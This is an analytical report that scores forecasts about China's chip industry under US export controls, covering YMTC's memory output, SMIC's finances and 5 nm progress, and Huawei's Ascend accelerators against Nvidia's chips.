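TrendForce published *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) the day after that listing. It predicted that YMTC's output, measured in bits of storage, would fall by 7% in 2023, having first forecast 60% growth and then 18%. It expected YMTC to struggle to raise yields on its 128-layer and 232-layer chips without American parts and support, while competitors added layers and cut costs until YMTC could no longer compete. TrendForce thought the company might have to return to older, flat memory or make simple logic chips unless it got off the Entity List.

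YMTC had reached 267 layers by August 2026 and was still under Entity List restrictions, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint estimated that YMTC accounted for 16.5% of global NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK hynix (Kwon, 2026, *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*). The company aims for first place by the end of 2027, according to Wang's *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (2026).

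YMTC also earned 33.4 billion yuan (about $5 billion) on revenue of 47.0 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than its combined profits from all earlier years, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). High memory prices during the AI boom probably explain much of this 71% net margin, so the layer count and the shipments are better evidence that TrendForce's warning was wrong.

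TrendForce was partly right. It expected YMTC to be confined to mainland China, and Counterpoint still regards winning foreign customers for YMTC's data-centre drives as a major test. YMTC sells relatively few of these expensive drives, so it ranked only fifth by revenue in the quarter when it ranked third by shipments. The controls also did real damage at first. Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* in late 2024 that earlier US controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese NAND production, though perhaps only temporarily. But TrendForce wrongly expected the damage to compound until YMTC had to leave the market, and YMTC is still there almost two years after the end of 2024.

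Part of the explanation is a technique called Xtacking, in which YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds the wafers together. Kwon reports that this has helped the company add layers using equipment it already owns. YMTC had also started preparing before any significant US controls applied to it. From 2019, more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked full-time on replacing American technology, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites.

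### SMIC's revenue and profit

SMIC did not collapse either. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) gives the figures for the year before the controls and the four years that followed:

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Profit for shareholders ($ billion) | Spending on plant and equipment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.44 | 30.8% | 1.70 | 4.12 |
| 2022 | 7.27 | 38.0% | 1.82 | 6.17 |
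| 2023 | 6.32 | 19.3% | 0.90 | 7.63 |
| 2024 | 8.03 | 18.0% | 0.49 | 7.66 |
| 2025 | 9.33 | 21.0% | 0.69 | 8.40 |

Revenue fell by 13% in 2023 before reaching new records. The controls may have contributed to that dip, but chipmakers elsewhere also struggled as the pandemic boom ended.

Profit fell for longer, with shareholders' profit dropping 73% between 2022 and 2024. Much of that drop reflects SMIC's own expansion, so it is weaker evidence of serious harm than it appears. Depreciation, the cost of buildings and machines spread over their useful lives, rose by $0.95 billion in those two years, equal to about 70% of the fall in operating profit. SMIC was spending more on new equipment when the forecasts of collapse implied it would be closing production lines.

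SMIC's profit recovered in 2026. In the second quarter it earned $479 million on revenue of $3.006 billion, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). In the third quarter it earned $428 million on revenue of $3.19 billion, with its factories running at 97.3% of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC earned more in those two quarters than in all of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was 67% above the $1.907 billion that SMIC (2022) reported for the last quarter before the controls, but the gross margin, at 29.9%, was about nine percentage points lower.

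These totals do not show how many advanced chips SMIC makes. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the strong third quarter to demand for AI-related products such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Factories generally make such chips on older processes, which the October rules largely did not restrict. SMIC could therefore have record sales even if the controls severely limited its 7 nm production.

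### Slowing China for years

Allen had argued in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022, that the controls would have a lasting effect. The rules restricted AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the components of those machines. Allen stressed that each restriction blocked a way around another. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own, but it would need American software and a factory willing to make them. Foreign factories would risk losing their American equipment if they accepted the order. Chinese factories needed American machines too, and Chinese toolmakers needed American parts to build replacements.

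Allen also expected the performance gap to widen, because Washington intended to keep the performance limit for exported chips fixed, so China would stay at that limit while other countries advanced.

Allen gave no number of years in the essay, and in parts of it he came close to predicting a halt. He described a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" and thought SMIC and YMTC might have to "slow or halt production" at their advanced plants. Some of the strongest passages describe what Washington wanted, such as putting SMIC's 14 nm line out of business, so they should not count as forecasts. Allen also warned that China had been hoarding equipment and that the consequences were "not yet clear".

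The advanced plants kept running, and within eleven months of the controls Huawei was selling a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor. Allen's information about SMIC was out of date. The essay described 14 nm mass production as an achievement of 2022, eight years behind Intel, although TechInsights had reported a 7 nm SMIC chip that July. That mistake would naturally lead to underestimating what SMIC could do with the machines it already had.

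The stockpile mattered a great deal. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had bought. Allen took this to mean that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

The prediction of a widening gap held up for about three years, as Nvidia's best chips increasingly outperformed those it could sell to China. Then Washington approved sales of the H200, which closed most of that gap. Forecasting how long the controls will slow China therefore depends partly on predicting American politics. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* accounted for this by making long-term success conditional on new institutions and sustained high-level attention.

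### Speeding up self-reliance

A month before the October rules, Washington had restricted sales of Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China. Critics argued that this would help Chinese chip designers. Nvidia held an estimated 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, so local designers could not win enough customers to pay for better products. If Nvidia had to leave, its customers would turn to local designers. The critics expected data-centre operators to suffer at first, but China to end up with a stronger chip industry.

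Allen called this reasoning sound but thought the October rules addressed it, because extra customers are little use to a chip designer if no factory can make its chips. His argument therefore depends on how well the equipment controls work.

Gwern combined the two views, fearing an immediate collapse but also calling embargoes "one-shot weapons" that lose their force over time. Three days after the rules came out, Carpenter (2022) reported in *Chip companies are already slumping* that executives and analysts expected them to hurt the US industry. Lam Research, one of the three largest American toolmakers, warned that it could lose up to $2.5 billion in revenue.

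Sales did not go as predicted. Combined revenue for Lam, Applied Materials and KLA grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to Allen's later study, which used an estimate for 2024. The most likely reason is that Chinese customers bought early because they expected tighter rules, so some of the predicted losses may still come later. American factories did less well than American companies. The ratio of the three firms' equipment sales in China to US equipment exports there rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, because the firms increasingly shipped from plants abroad.

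If the controls had sped up Chinese self-reliance, Chinese toolmakers should have been among the main beneficiaries. They had grown, but by 2023 they supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought and 3.2% of what chipmakers bought worldwide. The research firm Bernstein estimated their share of the Chinese market at 15%. Nearly all of their machines were for older processes.

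Research spending is a more direct test of the acceleration argument. Allen collected accounts from the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that their research spending grew very rapidly both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021, which fits poorly with that argument. Allen suggests that the 2022 rules may have cut these companies off from foreign expertise, or that their customers' rush to stockpile foreign machines left less demand for Chinese ones.

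However, the data omit Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the main Chinese lithography company, and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, because these companies do not publish such accounts. A crash programme might well be concentrated in them. The figures also end too soon to capture machines that take many years to develop.

Allen accepts that US pressure increased China's determination. When Washington cut off American chips to the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point. But China had already set targets in 2015 for making its own chip equipment, including immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Allen concludes that no change in US policy would now persuade China to stop trying to replace foreign tools. Ma, writing in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who also consider domestic substitution irreversible,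 whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, loosening the controls would do little to slow China's efforts.

### What China would have built without the controls

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller argues that without export controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With more money from Beijing, it would then have outgrown Samsung and Intel to become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western companies would have invested less, expecting Chinese competition to push prices down, and CXMT would have been better placed to make HBM. By comparison, China was a marginal producer in 2025, when Huawei was expected to make only 200,000 AI chips.

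The first step is well supported, since the Dutch government had already licensed the sale of one machine, but the later steps are less certain. SMIC had designed both N+1 and N+2 to work without EUV, so the machines would have mattered mostly for the generations after 7 nm. Owning them doesn't guarantee success either. Samsung had EUV, yet its processor core only matched SMIC's in the comparison by Patel and colleagues. Beijing also provided some of its money in response to American pressure, so without the controls SMIC might have had better machines but less state support.

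Miller's alternative world begins in 2019, so it may show that six years of restrictions had a large effect, but it cannot show how much the October 2022 rules added. By October 2022, SMIC already had no EUV machines and had been on the Entity List for almost two years.

It would be fairer to judge those rules by what China lost after October 2022. Its losses included American equipment and servicing, and access to TSMC's factories, which Chinese AI chip designers could no longer use for their best products. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* estimates that designers such as Biren and Cambricon had been perhaps only a year behind Nvidia in chip design. Without the rules, China might have had competitive accelerators made by TSMC, regardless of what SMIC could make. Those chips might still have sold poorly, because customers would have had to give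 up CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming software.

Allen compares industries and finds that China has made its greatest progress where the United States applied no export controls, notably in solar cells and electric vehicles. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to develop also serve its Chinese rivals. Free trade can therefore speed up Chinese self-reliance too, which is a strong objection to the claim that only controls do so.

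Allen's comparison of chip equipment with solar equipment is weaker evidence that controls slow China down, because China might have progressed slowly in chip equipment even without them. Washington restricts chip equipment partly because it is so hard to make, and Allen himself sees technical complexity as the biggest difference between the two.

Allen's other argument is a thought experiment about nuclear submarines. If the United States offered to sell them to China, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. So the loss of sales is a poor reason to think that exports would preserve an American lead. The example shows that selling can help a rival catch up, but not how much a ban would delay a determined rival.

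YMTC is the hardest case for both sides. It fell under severe controls and still became the third-largest NAND supplier by shipments, so controls did not prevent rapid progress. But it began replacing American technology in 2019 because it feared controls. That was three years before the October 2022 rules, so it is difficult to credit those rules with its success. Any comparison of China before and after October 2022 also treats the earlier years as free of the policy's influence, even though companies were already reacting to the controls they expected.

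### Why both verdicts are defensible

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits the controls with keeping EUV machines out of China and holding Huawei's output to a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. It also faults them for letting Chinese chipmakers buy and adapt older immersion DUV machines.

Assessments differ because they use different standards of comparison. The earlier controls failed in their aim of holding SMIC at 10 nm, but they worked compared with the world Miller describes, in which China has a rival to TSMC. Controls can also work by raising costs. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an expert who considers the chip controls effective despite smuggling, because they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development.

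Progress in Chinese AI models is another standard for judging the controls. Miller concluded in 2025 that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models, which scored close to American ones on benchmarks. That contradicts Gwern's forecast of stagnation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Readers can therefore cite Miller's article as evidence of success if they think the controls were meant to limit Chinese chip production, or of failure if they think the goal was to hold back Chinese AI.

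## The 5 nm chip

The Mate 60 Pro led observers to ask how soon SMIC would reach the next node. Several had answered by the end of 2024, and most thought SMIC could make 5 nm chips with the immersion DUV machines it already had. They disagreed mainly about the cost.

### Forecasts after the Mate 60 Pro

Two weeks after the phone went on sale, Patel and colleagues predicted that if export restrictions stayed as they were, Huawei and SMIC would have "a true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026", with large AI chips soon afterward. They thought SMIC's N+3 process could fit more than 130 million transistors on a square millimetre, because ASML's NXT:1980i machines align successive exposures accurately enough for acceptable yields.

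Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president and the first person to propose immersion lithography, agreed but gave no date. According to the South China Morning Post, he told Bloomberg in October 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the ASML machines it already operated.

The forecast with the nearest deadline came from the Financial Times, which reported in early February 2024 that SMIC was preparing lines in Shanghai to mass-produce a 5 nm phone processor for Huawei. SMIC aimed to be ready by the end of that year, according to Mora in *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips*. The lines used American machines that SMIC had stockpiled and lithography machines that ASML had shipped in 2023, according to the Financial Times text reposted by Today in the Markets. Van Gerven noted that a 5 nm AI chip would follow if the phone chip succeeded. Like most of the 7 nm forecasts that gave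 a date, this one relayed SMIC's own plan. Yet within a week a briefing was titled *China’s 5nm chip capability deepens Western concern* (2024), as if China already had the capability.

Two mistakes made 5 nm seem closer than it was. Huawei had listed a laptop with a 5 nm processor, the Kirin 9006C, and Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* presumed that SMIC had made it. AleksandarK's *Huawei Still Ships 5 nm TSMC Chips in its Laptops* reported that TechInsights took the laptop apart and found a TSMC chip. Some people also believed that N+2, the process used for the Mate 60 Pro's chip, was already a 5 nm-class node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Evidence mounts that China has sanctions-defying 5nm tech*.

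The sceptics had more doubts about whether 5 nm production made economic sense than about whether it was technically feasible. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered whether Huawei and SMIC merely wanted to show the Chinese government that 5 nm was possible. "If money is no object, then it might happen," Fuller told the Financial Times.

Triolo, who had predicted in 2021 that Chinese chipmaking would stop advancing near 14 nm, made a more precise forecast in late 2024. In *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, published in American Affairs, he wrote that N+3 could come close to the density of TSMC's N6 or Samsung's 5 nm process, and that the generation after that might at best be slightly less capable than N5, TSMC's original 5 nm process. He reported that most industry observers saw 5 nm as the limit for DUV, and cited a supplier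 of chip materials who thought SMIC had not yet fully mastered quadruple patterning.

### What 5 nm would cost

Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total processing cost would rise by roughly 17%, which they rounded to 20%. Chip engineers quoted by Asia Times in February 2024 thought a 5 nm chip made with DUV could cost several times as much as one made with EUV.

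These estimates can both be right, because the first is for a wafer and the second is for a working chip. Patel and colleagues said that lower yields would add to their figure. The Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If that premium applied to whole wafers, Huawei would pay at least 1.4 times TSMC's price for less than a third as many working chips, or more than four times as much for each working chip.

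Yield therefore matters far more than the extra exposures, and outsiders' estimates of it varied widely. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reports the 2025 figures from the investment bank TD Cowen and the consultant Sam Wang.

| Estimate | Date | 7 nm yield | 5 nm yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers quoted by Asia Times | February 2024 | 50% | 30–40% |
| TD Cowen | June 2025 | 60–70% | Below 20%, on a pilot line |
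| Sam Wang | June 2025 | 25–46% | 15–36% |

TD Cowen put the 7 nm yield at under 40% when the Mate 60 Pro came out, which supports the lower estimates from 2023. If the bank was right, SMIC improved that process considerably in less than two years. A yield below 20% on a pilot line is therefore a poor guide to the yield the process will eventually reach.

Wang's ranges cover three Huawei chips, from a phone processor to a large AI accelerator. If the ends of each range correspond to the smallest and largest chips, moving to 5 nm would reduce the number of working dies by about a fifth for the phone processor and two-fifths for the accelerator.

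### The laptop

In May 2025 Huawei launched the MateBook Fold, a laptop with a new processor called the Kirin X90. Reports from China described the chip as SMIC's first at 5 nm. *Huawei's newest Kirin X90 chip allegedly manufactured on new SMIC 5 nm* (Ganti, 2025) reports that one analyst had learned that SMIC was producing 3,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield.

Even if that was true, the operation would have been small. A 300 mm wafer holds about 450 dies of 140 square millimetres, the size of Huawei's next phone processor. At a 20% yield, 3,000 wafers a month would give about 270,000 working chips a month, or a little over 3 million a year. Huawei's 2023 projections had implied about 20 million phones with the 7 nm chip that year.

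On 2 June, Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights accepted the rumour in *Huawei announces 5nm* (Hutcheson, 2025). He wrote that Huawei seemed to have reached 5 nm a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023, and that it would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter with each node.

Three weeks later, Hutcheson's own firm, TechInsights, refuted the rumour. *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified the chip's process as the one used in the Mate 60 Pro, a phone then almost two years old. TechInsights took this as a sign that SMIC probably could not yet produce a 5 nm equivalent at scale. The teardown proves only that Huawei did not use such a process in this laptop, but it is consistent with TD Cowen's account that the process had not moved beyond a pilot line.

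### N+3 in a phone

N+3 reached customers in late 2025, in the Kirin 9030 that powers Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights was still calling N+3 a 5 nm process in June. After TechInsights measured the chip, its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), dated 11 December, described N+3 as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm technology and significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, however, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology".

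N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than TSMC's N6 has, but about 18% below the roughly 138 million that Ahmad and Wagner treat as equivalent to TSMC's N5. It is also below the 130 million that SemiAnalysis, which produced both analyses, gave for N+3 in 2023.

N+3 is still substantially denser than N+2. SMIC made the basic cells of its logic circuits 9.5% shorter and placed the transistor gates 9.5% closer together. Each cell therefore takes up 18% less area (0.905 × 0.905 = 0.82), and about 22% more cells fit in the same space. By this calculation, N+3 closes a little under half of the density gap between N+2 and TSMC's N5.

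Density also makes the chip look better than it is. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Apple's chip benefits from a newer TSMC process and a better core design, so SMIC is responsible for only part of this gap.

### Why the next step is harder

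With immersion DUV, one round of self-aligned patterning reaches a pitch of about 40 nm, and a second reaches about 20 nm. A layer that needs a pitch much smaller than 40 nm therefore takes much more work to make.

SMIC made that jump on one wiring layer between N+2 and N+3. The pitch of the lowest layer shrank from about 40 nm to 32.5 nm, which requires the second round. The next two layers, at 38 nm and 40 nm, still need only one. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC would have to shrink those two layers to about 36 nm and 35 nm to match the density of TSMC's N5, and both would then probably need a second round. An EUV machine can in principle print any of these pitches in a single exposure.

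Each extra round adds steps and masks, and so more chances to ruin the die. The fourfold method also turns small variations in film thickness into variations in the finished wires. On N+3's lowest layer, the wires alternate between widths of roughly 21.5 nm and 24 nm.

SMIC could avoid part of this by spacing one layer more loosely, but its designers would then have less room to route connections. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but they expect the combination to make the next process harder to develop than N+3 was, with a longer wait, higher costs and less margin for error.

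### Signs of volume production in 2026

By early December 2026 there was good evidence that SMIC was making N+3 chips commercially, but not that it was making anything as dense as TSMC's N5.

Published capacity figures help little because they lump several nodes together. Improve the News' *Will SMIC Begin Mass Production of 5nm or 5nm-Class Logic Chips* collects several. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia put China's output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month, with the aim of reaching 100,000 within one to two years. Two months earlier, the website FinancialContent had estimated SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 60,000. The outlet China Crunch expected SMIC to expand 5 nm production from pilot lines to as many as 30,000 wafers a month by late 2026.

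Other evidence makes that expansion look unlikely. In February SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, warned that equipment the company had bought might not be running in production lines before the end of the year. In July *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described a shortage of 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design. Running 5 nm lines at scale would presumably have relieved some of that shortage.

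Huawei's latest phone chip is not made on a newer process either. The company unveiled the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026 and said it had raised transistor density without relying on conventional shrinking (TechNode, 2026). Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that a teardown found an N+3 die bonded to an N+2 die, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Lin had expected something like this in 2023, telling Bloomberg that China would probably try advanced packaging to make more powerful chips, the South China Morning Post reported.

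Stacking makes transistor density harder to compare. If Huawei counts the transistors in both layers of a two-layer chip but the area of only one, the chip can exceed the density of TSMC's N5 even though neither layer comes close on its own. A fair comparison with N5 has to measure each layer separately.

Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, would rather ignore node names. In *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), Xie claims that Chinese logic chips already perform at 7 nm and 5 nm levels, but concedes that multipatterning is slow, expensive, and better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer products.

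### How many years behind

TechInsights estimated that SMIC was four years behind the leading chipmakers in 2023 and six years behind in 2026. TechInsights' *Can't forecast?* ridicules the phrase "significant advancement" in a Tom's Hardware headline about N+3, arguing that a company falling further behind is hardly advancing.

Tom's Hardware also had a point, since TSMC needed EUV for N6 and SMIC exceeded that node's density without it. The two assessments use different measures. On these rounded figures, SMIC was four years behind the leaders in 2023 and six years behind in 2026, so it moved from their 2019 level to their 2020 level. That is real progress, but SMIC advanced only about as far in three years as the leaders had in one.

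Six years also fits the dates of TSMC's N5 process. Huawei was among the first N5 customers before it lost access to TSMC in late 2020, and SMIC still had no equivalent in late 2026.

Other methods give smaller gaps. Triolo mentions teardowns from 2024 that supposedly placed SMIC only three years behind TSMC, and warns that such claims can mislead. Lee repeats SemiAnalysis's finding that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed like a three-year-old flagship phone when it launched. That performance depends partly on Huawei's chip design, so the comparison probably understates how far behind SMIC's manufacturing is.

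### Scores under three definitions

The table scores the forecasts in three ways. The first counts N+3 as 5 nm, as Patel and colleagues did in 2023 and TechInsights still did in June 2025. The second requires the density of TSMC's N5. The third requires volume production of N+3 at a viable yield. Errors are in months, measured from the end of the predicted period.

| Forecast | By label | By density of TSMC's N5 | Volume at viable yield |
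|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023: a 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 | 0 | Open until the end of 2026 | Open; yield unknown |
| Lin, October 2023: SMIC can reach 5 nm with existing machines | Right; no date to score | Not reached; no date to score | No forecast |
| Financial Times, February 2024: mass production by the end of 2024 | About +11 for a product on sale | At least +23 | Unknown; at least +23 if the yield is still too low |
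| Triolo, late 2024: N+3 close to TSMC's N6, the next process just short of N5 | No forecast | Right about N+3; the next process is still open | No forecast |

With less than a month left, Patel and colleagues' forecast is fully correct if the chip is judged by its label, but close to a miss if it is judged by density. The forecast was conditional on unchanged restrictions, and the United States tightened its rules the month after it was made. It is hard to say how much that mattered. 3DTested attributes SMIC's progress beyond N+2 to equipment it bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, which the later rules could not take away. But those rules may have limited how many production lines SMIC could build.

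The Financial Times report was too optimistic under every definition that gives a score. It estimated that SMIC's yield was less than a third of TSMC's, which may help explain why the plan slipped.

Whether Khan was right in 2021 that China could not get past 7 nm without EUV also depends on the definition. SMIC has done so if N+3 counts as a 5 nm process, but measured by density, it still had not almost six years later.

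No forecast in the table has a negative error. As with 7 nm, the forecasts that gave dates were about right or expected slightly too much of SMIC. The viable-yield column could still change this, because N+3 may already cover its costs and SMIC would have little reason to announce it.

### Did forecasters extrapolate from 7 nm?

Hutcheson clearly counted the laptop's chip as a new node. The prediction that China would catch up by 2031 assumed a new Chinese node every seven quarters, which is also the time between the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023 and the laptop in May 2025. The laptop turned out to use an old process, which removed the latest evidence for that pace. The Kirin 9030 arrived about nine quarters after the Mate 60 Pro, and its N+3 process was only about half a step toward 5 nm.

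The case is less clear for Patel and colleagues. SMIC had taken about two years to go from 14 nm to 7 nm, and adding two or three years to August 2023 gives their window of 2025 or 2026. But they also had independent reasons, such as the accuracy of the lithography machines and the cost of extra exposures. Lin drew on a career in immersion lithography, and the Financial Times was reporting a plan. The phone probably made all of these forecasts easier to believe, even those that were not based on it.

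The 7 nm chip was a poor guide to the next node because SMIC had followed TSMC's example at 7 nm and had none to follow for 5 nm without EUV. Triolo pointed out in 2024 that Huawei and SMIC were pushing DUV further than TSMC and Intel ever had. He had badly underestimated SMIC at 7 nm, but his forecast for N+3 was the most accurate of the group, and in it he compared the process with a specific TSMC node instead of relying on the label "5 nm".

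## The performance of Chinese AI accelerators

SMIC's processes matter for AI because Huawei builds its Ascend accelerators on them. Forecasts of Chinese accelerators' performance were vaguer than forecasts of process nodes. They rarely named a speed or a year, and forecasters used "competitive" to mean several different things.

### What "competitive" meant

In December 2018, MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry* credited China with "a head start" in specialised AI chips. In *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) judged that two Chinese accelerators, Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019 and Biren's BR100 of 2022, had been "in some respects competitive" with the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2020. The October 2022 rules cut off access to the foreign factories on which both chips depended.

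The description of Biren as "competitive" was based on one speed test, in which its server answered 14,000 language-model queries a second, compared with 12,000 to 19,000 for servers with A100s. But the test used a model with about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, and Grunewald and Phenicie warned that results might differ for larger models.

They also wrote 18 questions for the forecasting platform Metaculus, none about how fast a Chinese accelerator would be. The closest was whether Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the French company OVH would buy Chinese-designed accelerators before 2028. That is a demanding test, because those companies can buy from Nvidia instead. It also doesn't measure performance alone, since they might refuse a good Chinese chip for political reasons.

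TrendForce's *China Continues to Enhance AI Chip Self-Sufficiency* (2023) reported that Baidu had ordered more than a thousand of Huawei's new Ascend 910B chips, but its title also said that high-end development "remains constrained". According to the copy on TechPowerUp, the 910B was slightly slower than Nvidia's A800, and its software differed so much from Nvidia's CUDA that customers used the chip less efficiently. TrendForce saw considerable potential for improvement but gave no date.

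The easiest forecast to score is Patel and colleagues' prediction that large AI chips would soon follow a 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, reported in 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses SMIC's N+3 process and was in mass production in the first quarter of that year, a few months after N+3 first appeared in a phone. If N+3 counts as 5 nm, Patel and colleagues had the timing right.

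Much of the disagreement about quality is over how far a designer can improve a chip without a better manufacturing process. Grunewald and Phenicie attribute most progress in AI chips to design. They cite Nvidia's estimate that over a decade smaller transistors made its chips 2.5 times faster at running AI models, while better designs made them 400 times faster. This suggests that a company stuck on an old process could still improve its chips a great deal. However, much of the 400-fold gain came from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that this can continue. Nvidia can also improve its designs while moving to better processes.

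### The chips Huawei made

The table compares Huawei's main accelerators with Nvidia chips of the same year. Speed is in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so only speeds at the same bit length are comparable. The 910C's speed is derived from Epoch AI's production estimates, which imply that it is 79% of the H100's at 16 bits. The 910B's figures are half of the 910C's, because TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) describes the 910C as two 910B chips combined. In the last two rows, Huawei's figures are plans, and some of Nvidia's are Epoch AI's estimates.

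| Year | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead in speed | Nvidia's lead in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 910B: 0.39 PFLOPS (16-bit), 64 GB, 1.6 TB/s | H100: 0.99 PFLOPS (16-bit), 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 2.5× | 2.1× |
| 2025 | 910C: 0.78 PFLOPS (16-bit), 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | B300: about 2.3 PFLOPS (16-bit), 288 GB, 8 TB/s | 2.9× | 2.5× |
| 2026 | 950DT: 2 PFLOPS (4-bit), 144 GB, 4 TB/s | B300: 13.5 PFLOPS (4-bit), 288 GB, 8 TB/s | 6.8× | 2.0× |
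| 2027 | 960DT: 4 PFLOPS (4-bit), 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s | Rubin: about 35 PFLOPS (4-bit), 288 GB, 22 TB/s | 8.8× | 2.3× |
| 2028 | 970: 8 PFLOPS (4-bit), 288 GB, 14.4 TB/s | Rubin Ultra: about 38 PFLOPS (4-bit), 256 GB, 31 TB/s | 4.8× | 2.2× |

Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth is fairly steady at a little over two to one. Its lead in speed varies more, partly because the table switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers in 2026. The last row probably understates Nvidia's lead, because Huawei's 970 isn't due until the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start shipping its next generation, Feynman, that year.

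The lag in years also depends on the measure. The 910B came out three years after the A100 and was roughly as fast. The 910C was still a little slower than the H100 three years after the H100's release. Epoch AI puts the 950DT four years behind because its 8-bit speed is only half that of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. The lag on that measure is actually longer than four years, since the 950DT has still not caught up. But the two chips have similar bandwidth, and the 950DT can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support. At 4-bit precision, the 950DT matches the H100's 8-bit speed.

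The 950 has lower raw arithmetic performance than the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reduced the two processor dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably to improve yield. Under the yield formula used earlier for the Mate 60 Pro's chip, 57% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 39% of the larger ones, assuming the defect density of 0.14 that Patel and colleagues had heard for SMIC's N+2 process.

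Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because TSMC made many of them. A teardown of the chip also found Korean HBM, so the 910C is a poor guide to what China can make by itself. The 950 is a better guide, and it too shows signs of a memory shortage. Its first version, the 950PR, has only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI thinks it uses cheaper memory than HBM. Huawei markets it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's request, because prefill depends less on bandwidth than generating the answer does.

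### Cost, software and training

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same bandwidth per dollar. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If Epoch AI's $20,000 was the price before that increase, the B300 now provides 5.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.6 times as much bandwidth.

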